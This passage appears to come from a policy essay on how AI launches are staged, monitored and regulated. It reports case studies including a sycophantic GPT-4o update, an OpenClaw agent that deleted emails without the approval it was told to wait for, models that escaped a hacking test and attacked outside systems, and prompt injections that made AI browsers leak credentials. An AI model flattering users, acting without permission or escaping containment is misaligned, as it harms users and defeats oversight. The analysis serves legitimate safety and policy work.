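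The main danger with Mythos Preview was deliberate misuse, so choosing trustworthy users reduced the risk directly. But a preview without incidents would be weak evidence that a general release would be safe, because security teams at large companies will not show Anthropic what criminals would try.

The restriction could still give defenders a head start, but finding flaws faster helps only if somebody has time to repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. Another 4,866 had been reported to the people who maintain the software.

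### Who waits, and who goes first?

Staging delays benefits. Someone who can't use a mouse may want a browsing agent now, and the isotretinoin failures show that access controls can do harm. How much the delay matters depends on the product. A stage with 50,000 users who each run one session a day would reach 300,000 sessions in six days. With a six-week wait for late discoveries, the total delay would be about seven weeks. If the agent harms one user in 1,000, this stage would harm about 50 people, while an immediate release to a million would harm about 1,000. For most features that act in people's accounts, a seven-week delay seems reasonable, provided the company is looking for the harm. A minor change to a menu's layout doesn't need the same wait.

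The complaint that staging favours insiders is stronger. Anthropic limited its browser pilot to people who already paid for its most expensive individual plan. They got the feature early but also took on the risk of going first. A company could instead hold a lottery among everyone who wants to join, and reserve places for groups it lacks evidence about, such as people who use screen readers. This would be fairer and make the results more useful.

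A lottery would defeat the purpose of a release like Mythos Preview, but selecting the participants can be unfair. The chosen organisations could secure their systems before their competitors, and the company that chose them may also be their supplier. Anthropic could reduce this unfairness by publishing its selection criteria, letting an outside body hear appeals and including volunteers who maintain widely used free software. It could also set a date on which it must either widen access or explain publicly why it has not.

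## How were harms found after earlier AI launches?

Companies had tested most of the products below before launch and released some in stages. Users, journalists and outside researchers still found problems that the companies had missed or not acted on.

### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). People joined a waitlist, and Microsoft planned to admit millions within weeks.

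According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began exploring the underlying model, GPT-4, in late summer 2022, months before it released the chatbot. A team of experts repeatedly attacked the chatbot before release. Microsoft also developed a way to simulate conversations that could turn harmful. Staff wrote templates, an AI model played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

Within days of the new Bing's launch, users shared conversations in which the chatbot became belligerent. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, linked such behaviour to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of what it was answering or copy the user's tone. That same week, 71% of ratings on the AI's answers were thumbs-up, so the problem was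 hard to see in the average rating.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. Users asked for longer chats, and on 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

When Microsoft announced the first limit, it said about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Chats that long were common enough that a random sample of 300 chats would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Microsoft could have tested long chats before launch if someone had listed them as a gap in its evidence.

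Microsoft had also received a warning 76 days before the launch, in a complaint posted on its support forum on 23 November 2022 (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). A user in India, where Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot since late 2020, reported that it had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her that nobody would believe her if she complained. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what other users saw in February.

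Another forum user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative was not sure whether the complaint concerned Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). After the launch, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that the tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

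The forum complaint was a spontaneous report, and it apparently never reached anyone who could investigate it. If a plan had required customer service staff to pass on such complaints, Microsoft could have tried to reproduce the problem before launch. The Indian tests used older models, so Microsoft could not have known from the complaint alone how the new one would behave.

### Browse with Bing

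OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser in March 2023, starting with a small group from a waitlist. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), internal and external testers had found that, without safeguards, ChatGPT's new tools could send fraudulent emails or carry out prompt injections. OpenAI therefore let the browser retrieve pages but not submit forms. The browser also obeyed robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should avoid.

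OpenAI began offering ChatGPT's browsing feature to all Plus subscribers on 12 May and switched it off on 3 July, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. If a user asked for the full text of a web page, the browser sometimes supplied it. Users had discovered that this let them read paywalled articles, as Mogg (2023) reported in *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*.

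By then, 102 days had passed since the first release and 52 since the wider one. Nobody has published when a user first noticed the flaw. Users who found it got free articles, so they had little reason to complain, and the publishers who lost out could not see the conversations.

OpenAI had promised in its launch post to respect content creators. If a written plan had listed publishers among those whom browsing might harm, a tester would have had an obvious reason to check that promise by requesting the full text of a few dozen subscription articles.

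The staged release did keep the flaw from reaching free users, and it let OpenAI withdraw browsing while leaving the rest of ChatGPT running. OpenAI cited what it had learned as the reason for starting with a beta. Browsing returned after 86 days, on 27 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet again* notes that the announcement mentioned better compliance with robots.txt but not paywalls, so readers could not tell from it whether OpenAI had fixed the original problem.

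### AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the US AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the usual search results. It had tested the feature with deliberate attacks, samples of typical queries and a share of live searches. Within about two weeks, users had found an overview that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another that presented a joke about eating rocks as advice.

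According to *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the errors, hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before. One of the few web pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue suggestion was an example of bad advice from discussion forums.

A sample of typical queries would not have included the one about rocks. But people who know the web know that it contains jokes, so Google could have listed misread humour as a potential risk. Testers could then have taken satirical pages and written queries for which those pages were the best match.

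Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on material from users' posts. It also reported that many of the screenshots on social media were fake, including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in hot cars. Google could check its own systems to see whether an overview had appeared, but an outsider could only repeat the search and might get a different answer.

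The post contains two reassuring claims about quality, but neither is an error rate. Google described the overviews' accuracy as "on par" with featured snippets, the web page extracts it sometimes shows above other results, but gave no figure for either. It also found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes. If Google counted each distinct query once, a bad answer that a million people saw would count the same as one that a single person saw.

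In 2026, the AI company Oumi tested 4,326 overviews and judged 85% accurate when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026). The 9% error rate with Gemini 3 is at least 630,000 times the rate in Google's post, because Oumi counted wrong answers of every kind. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that at least one AI model had already failed each question. The error rate in ordinary searches could therefore be lower.

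Problems with health answers took much longer to find. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined results for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the featured snippets contained any medical safeguard, so matching featured snippets was not a demanding standard, at least for health.

In January 2026, about 20 months after the launch, *The Guardian* published an investigation in which health experts criticised overviews on several medical topics. Google disputed the findings and called many of the examples "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*. Gizmodo (2026) confirmed that Google nevertheless removed the overviews for two queries about the normal range for liver tests. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients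 When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that slightly different wordings could still produce an overview. In 2024, Google had written that it does not simply fix queries one by one.

The difference in timing makes sense, because people share obviously absurd advice, such as eating rocks, while a misleading range for a liver test looks like a correct one. A patient who wrongly concludes that a result is normal has no reason to report anything, so Google would have had to look for such errors itself. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows one way to do this. It put 3,611 health questions to Google and had an AI model grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written. Google could run a similar test before each change of model.

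### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Although the update did not add a tool, it belongs here because OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what its checks had missed.

The GPT‑4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

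OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company had before the launch:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

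OpenAI had to choose between the positive figures and the testers' unease, and it chose the figures. It later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on this harm. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the trial partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would be likely to score well. Drug researchers would face a similar problem if they tested an addictive painkiller by asking patients whether they wanted more of it.

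The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within five days, but only after it had reached everyone.

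A written plan seems more likely to have helped with this launch than with any of the others. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had led to a test that the update had to pass. A European-style plan would have listed sycophancy as a concern and required a way to measure it.

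The testers' warning is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published how often its experts feel that a model is slightly off before a launch that goes well. If they feel this before most launches, the warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

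### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, initially for Mac computers. It warned in the launch announcement that hidden instructions in a web page or email could mislead the browser's agent. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours attacking the agent, but still expected some attacks to get past its safeguards. It had also barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions.

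Within about a day of launch, an outside researcher had published an attack in which text hidden in an online document made Atlas print a phrase of the attacker's choosing instead of a summary. On 24 October, the security company NeuralTrust described a flaw in the box where users type either a web address or a request. An attacker could write an instruction that looked like a web address but was not a valid one. If a user pasted it into the box, Atlas could trust it as the user's own request.

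OpenAI had already named prompt injection as a risk, but a more detailed plan might have caught the flaw that NeuralTrust found. The plan could have listed every way a stranger's text can reach the agent, including copying and pasting, and assigned a test to each.

These demonstrations are not evidence that any user lost money or data. The researchers had no session records to show whether criminals had used the same attacks. OpenAI has since adopted the cycle of automated attacks and retraining described earlier.

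### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have Grok, xAI's AI chatbot, edit photos that other people had posted. Users soon asked it to put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, where the people in the photos could see them.

xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic images of real people and sexual images of children. Journalists had also reported in August 2025 that its earlier image and video tool could produce nude images of celebrities. The company therefore knew of the harm about four months before it released a feature that made the harm easier to cause. A risk plan would have needed a test of whether Grok refused such requests, and a limit on what it could do to a stranger's photo until it passed.

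On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image generation in public posts to paying subscribers. A few days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries had begun investigations by then.

Outsiders could estimate the scale because so many of the images were public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

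The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample. With that few images, sampling error alone is about 20% either way, so the total could plausibly lie between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judgements about which images were sexualised and which people looked under 18 add more uncertainty. The campaign group also did not examine the users' requests, so it could not determine how many images were edits of real photos made without consent. Even so, a random sample from a known total is much better evidence than a count of complaints.

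### An agent that emptied an inbox

The failures above mostly involved words and images. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described losing emails to OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on a person's computer. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval, but it began deleting them without it. Messages from Yue's phone did not stop the agent, so Yue had to run to the computer.

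Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier part of the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. This is one user's account of their own experience, but it clearly shows how a test can be too small to trigger a failure. A plan that listed very large inboxes as missing information would have given a reason to test one. Enforcing the approval rule in the software would also have been safer, because the rule would not have depended on the instruction staying in the conversation.

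### Who found what, and when

| Launch | Who found the problem | When | First response | Could a written plan have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | A user in India; later, other users and journalists | 76 days before launch; again within days of it | Limits on chat length after 10 days | Probably, by requiring tests of long chats and a review of complaints |
| Browse with Bing, March 2023 | Users | Within 102 days of first release | Withdrawn for 86 days | Probably, by listing publishers among those at risk |
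| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Users; later, researchers and *The Guardian* | About two weeks for absurd answers; well over a year for health answers | Technical changes; later, removal of two health summaries | Partly, by testing satire and health questions |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers; later, users and OpenAI's monitoring | Before launch; again within three days | Earlier version restored | Very likely, by requiring a test for sycophancy |
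| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Outside researchers | Within about a day | Further defences and retraining | Only a little, because OpenAI had named the main risk |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Users and the people in the photos | Within days; similar harm known for months | Restricted to subscribers, then certain edits blocked | Very likely, if a failed test could delay release |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The affected user | During the task | User stopped the agent | Partly, by testing a large inbox |

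These cases can't give a failure rate, because they are famous for going wrong in public. Companies that find a fault before launch rarely make the news, so there may be dozens of them for each case in the table, or very few.

Detection is also probably slower than these cases suggest. Most of these problems produced something a user could photograph and post, but the misleading liver ranges looked like ordinary answers and took far longer to attract attention. Harms that users never notice might not appear in a table like this.

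The judgements in the last column benefit from hindsight. A team writing a plan before launch might have listed 50 other concerns and still missed the risk that an AI would advise people to eat rocks. The argument for a plan is stronger for Bing Chat, the GPT-4o update and Grok, because someone had seen or discussed the problem before the launch. In those cases, the company needed someone responsible for following up the warning, with the authority to delay the release.

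## What does the law require before a new AI capability is launched?

No law in the EU, the UK or the US requires every AI company to write a safety plan before it gives a product a new tool. Some companies must assess the risks first, depending on what the product is for, how capable the underlying model is or how many people use the service. Even then, they usually don't need a regulator to approve the assessment before launch, whereas a drug company in the EU does.

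The laws can require a company to plan before launch, monitor afterwards and report serious incidents, but a company may have one of these duties without the others. A company that releases an AI product to users is usually a "provider" under the EU AI Act. The Act reserves "deployer" for organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool.

### Plans for high-risk uses

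The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a medicine's risk management plan is the monitoring plan in Article 72, which only high-risk systems need. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit as examples of high-risk uses. A general browsing assistant is not high-risk merely because it can open any website, but it would be if a company sold it to employers for sorting job applicants.

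The provider must include the plan in the technical documentation it prepares before sale. *Article 72*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider's monitoring to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. But for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider checks its own compliance, so a regulator may not see the plan unless it asks to.

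These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The postponement covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not Article 72 or Article 73, which deals with incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore lists both articles as applying from 2 August 2026. They will have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because no system formally counts as high-risk before then.

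The EU also dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Commission originally had to adopt one by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The EU argues that this lets companies fit the monitoring to their own organisation. But plans in different formats are harder to compare, and missing parts are easier to overlook.

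High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Giving a recruitment tool control of a browser could well be such a change. If so, the company would have to write its first plan.

### Reports on the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can add other models, and it notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

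Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show they comply with the law in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

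Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is similar to a published stopping rule, which Anthropic's browser rollout lacked. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that readers don't see only the flattering ones.

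The company must show the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies a shorter interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Office does not have to approve the report before release.

The Code requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include giving the model "access to additional tools" and integrating it into AI systems in new ways. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full new assessment before it offers the change to customers. Adding browser control can therefore require a new assessment before launch, but only if it materially undermines the original case.

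A company could try to avoid that deadline by arguing that it had changed only the product, not the model. The argument looks weak, because the Code lists access to tools among the ways a model can change, and signatories are expected to interpret its rules in light of their purpose. But the question appears to be unsettled.

The report's scope is a more serious limitation. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company adding a browser would have to assess whether the tool makes its model more capable of cyberattacks, but would not normally have to assess how often the agent will delete the wrong email.

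### Large platforms and search engines

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess their systemic risks every year and before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include illegal content and damage to elections, public health, children, privacy and consumer protection. This list is broad enough to cover leaks of private data by a browsing agent, but the law does not define "critical impact".

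The Commission first enforced the rule over TikTok Lite, an app released in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission feared that these rewards would be addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

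The case shows that the Commission can act within days when a company can't produce an assessment. But the case ended with a commitment, so the Commission never ruled on whether the rewards had a critical impact. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether a company's browsing agent would have a critical impact.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok, about a month after users started undressing people in photos with it. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions before it deployed them. Article 34 requires this of X because it is a very large platform. The article would not have applied if xAI had offered the same image editor only in a small separate app, however harmful the images.

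The AI Act now fills part of that gap. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Union, the ban also applies to a general image tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. The ban applies to companies of any size. It does not require a written plan, but a provider can hardly judge what is foreseeable without thinking about misuse before launch.

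ChatGPT will soon come under Article 34 too. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so the duty to assess new functions begins in January 2027.

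It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because people also use ChatGPT without searching the web and the Commission does not appear to have separated its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for leaving out an agent that acts inside a user's email account, because such an agent is further from search than an ordinary chat.

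### Britain, California and New York

The UK's Online Safety Act has the broadest trigger for a risk assessment. Before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, a company must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, from content that is harmful to them. The Act applies to search services and to services where users can see each other's content, however few users they have. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that AI tools which search several websites or databases can count as search services.

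A small company that adds web search to a chatbot may therefore need a risk assessment in the UK but not in the EU. The assessment would cover what users might find, such as a fraudulent shop, but would not clearly cover an agent buying the wrong thing from an honest shop. Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok on 12 January 2026 and is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

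California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Connecting an existing model to a browser probably doesn't count as modifying the model, though the law is ambiguous.

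Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If attackers used a browsing agent to steal $1,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the damage threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, with similar thresholds.

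The US has no federal law of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, so companies still have to follow them unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### Monitoring after launch

The Code of Practice has the most detailed monitoring rules already in use. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information after release about what their models can do, what they tend to do and what effects they have. A company that puts its model in its own product, such as a browser agent, must also monitor the model there.

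The European Commission lists methods that signatories must take into account, including:

- feedback from users
- anonymous reporting channels
- rewards for people who find flaws
- searches of social media and public forums
- analysis of usage logs with privacy protections

Companies do not have to use every method, and the Code sets no minimum reporting rate or number of sessions to check. A feedback button that hardly anyone presses could count towards compliance. The monitoring also has a narrow purpose, which is to find evidence that a systemic risk has become unacceptable.

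The rules on independent evaluators, who can look for weaknesses the company missed, are stricter. Signatories must give enough evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

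The Code also gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, with the company "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". It does not specify how many users each stage should have or what result should stop the rollout.

Under the Digital Services Act, very large services must pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. From January 2027, a researcher could ask OpenAI for data on ChatGPT's search function that only the company can see now. The American state laws focus on catastrophic risks and contain no general duty to look for everyday harm among users.

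### Reporting serious incidents

Companies have less freedom over when to report than over how to monitor:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
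| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough, as it is for reports about medicines. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company doesn't have to report an incident it never finds out about, so the usefulness of the reporting duty depends on how well the company monitors for incidents.

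The European Commission recognises part of this problem. The Code warns that companies can't reconstruct an incident solely from information gathered afterwards, because by then they may have lost or overwritten what they need. Signatories must keep the records they gather under these rules for at least five years.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. Providers normally report incidents to national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead. That should help the Office notice when incidents in several countries involve the same model.

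All of these rules cover only serious incidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises the AI Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition is even narrower, mainly covering catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries after someone steals a model or a company loses control of one, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. An agent that emptied someone's inbox would almost certainly fall outside California's definition.

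In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended a broader system for reporting adverse events, combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It argued mainly that testing before release misses some harms. SB 53 later adopted part of the idea by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But because the law defines these incidents so narrowly, the office is unlikely to receive the many reports of minor and moderate harm that drug regulators search for signals.

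### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

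The incident arose in internal testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. However, the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

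A company might therefore have to report an escape by a model already on sale, but not an identical escape by a model due for release next month. An intrusion that copied some files without damaging anything might also not count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition does not mention hacking. The Code does list serious cybersecurity breaches, but it applies only to companies that follow it.

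Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, and in early December it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far into internal testing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales under these rules.

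The exemption would not help a company whose agent caused harm during a pilot with customers, because the Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. A pilot with 1,000 paying subscribers is also not internal testing.

### Which browsing launches need no plan?

The legal requirements before launch depend more on the company and its market than on what the agent can do. The table covers the AI and platform laws described above, as they stood in early December 2026.

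| Launch | Duty to assess risk first? |
|---|---|
| A very large search engine, such as Google Search, adds an agent | Yes in the EU, if the agent is likely to have a critical impact; yes in the UK, if the change is significant |
| OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT's search | The same in the UK; in the EU, Article 34 applies only from January 2027 |
| A leading AI developer connects its existing model to a separate browser extension | In the EU, only if this undermines its case on systemic risk; probably not in California |
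| A start-up adds web search to a chatbot, using another company's model | Probably in the UK; no in the EU, California or New York |
| A start-up sells an agent that only fills in forms and sends emails | No |
| A company sells an agent for sorting job applicants | Not yet under the AI Act; from December 2027 in the EU |

The fifth row shows the clearest gap. An agent that sends emails and fills in forms can do more damage than one that only searches, but the start-up has too few users for the Digital Services Act and doesn't develop the model. The UK rules may not apply either, because the agent doesn't search the web or show users each other's content. Free software such as OpenClaw, which emptied Summer Yue's inbox, is usually in the same position.

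Other laws fill part of the gap. EU and UK data protection law requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, and an agent that reads whole inboxes could easily meet that test. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software, including browsers, to assess security risks before sale, and these seem to include prompt injection. Neither law would make a company plan for an agent that books a flight for the wrong day when no attacker is involved and no private data is leaked.

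Most of the other assessments also leave out accidents like that. A large AI developer may have to consider whether its browsing agent could help attack a power grid, and a company that runs a large search engine may have to consider whether its agent could spread illegal content. Neither has a clear duty to estimate before launch how often its agent will send, buy or delete something the user did not want.

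## Does web browsing need surveillance comparable to a medicine's?

Since the law leaves most accidents by browsing agents to the company's own judgement, each company has to decide how much planning is reasonable. The argument for a plan like a medicine's has five premises:

1. An AI that browses can cause harms that the same AI could not cause before.
2. Tests before launch can't show that those harms will be rare.
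3. Users will not report most of them.
4. The number of people exposed grows faster than the evidence about the harms.
5. Planning and monitoring cost little beside the harm they would prevent.

If all five premises are true, a company should write down the harms it fears before launch and search for them systematically afterward. Each premise is at least partly true, but how true depends on what the agent can do.

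### What researchers have made AI browsers do

Ordinary browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another. This lets people keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious site in the next. An agent that sees everything its user sees may still carry information from one site to the other.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers and browser assistants at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, they got one website to steal data from another. They found the conditions for similar thefts in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, but an attacker would first need a successful prompt injection. The other three products, and Atlas outside agent mode, gave their agents less access to the page.

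LayerX, which sells browser security, reported in 2026 that all six tools it tested copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none of the tools recognised the theft as a breach of its safety rules. The test was controlled, and the credentials came from a harmless file. LayerX benefits commercially if AI browsers look unsafe. It also published no success rate for the attack, so readers can't tell whether the tools failed every time or only once.

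| Tool | Washington study | LayerX test | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Data theft demonstrated in agent mode | Leaked credentials | Declined the Washington report; fixed the LayerX problem |
| Claude in Chrome | Conditions for theft | Leaked credentials | No reply to Washington; its fix for the LayerX problem failed |
| Perplexity Comet | Conditions for theft | Leaked credentials | Declined the Washington report; closed LayerX's |
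| Chrome with Gemini | Conditions for theft | Not included | Discussed the findings with Washington |
| Brave Leo and Edge with Copilot | Conditions not found | Not included | Discussed the findings with Washington |
| Firefox AI Mode | Conditions not found | Not included | No reply to Washington |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Not included | Leaked credentials | No reply to LayerX |

The responses to LayerX are as LayerX reported them. Perplexity had not replied to Roesner and Kohlbrenner when they wrote their paper, but the University of Washington later announced that Perplexity had declined their report. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser is in the table, paid for part of the research.

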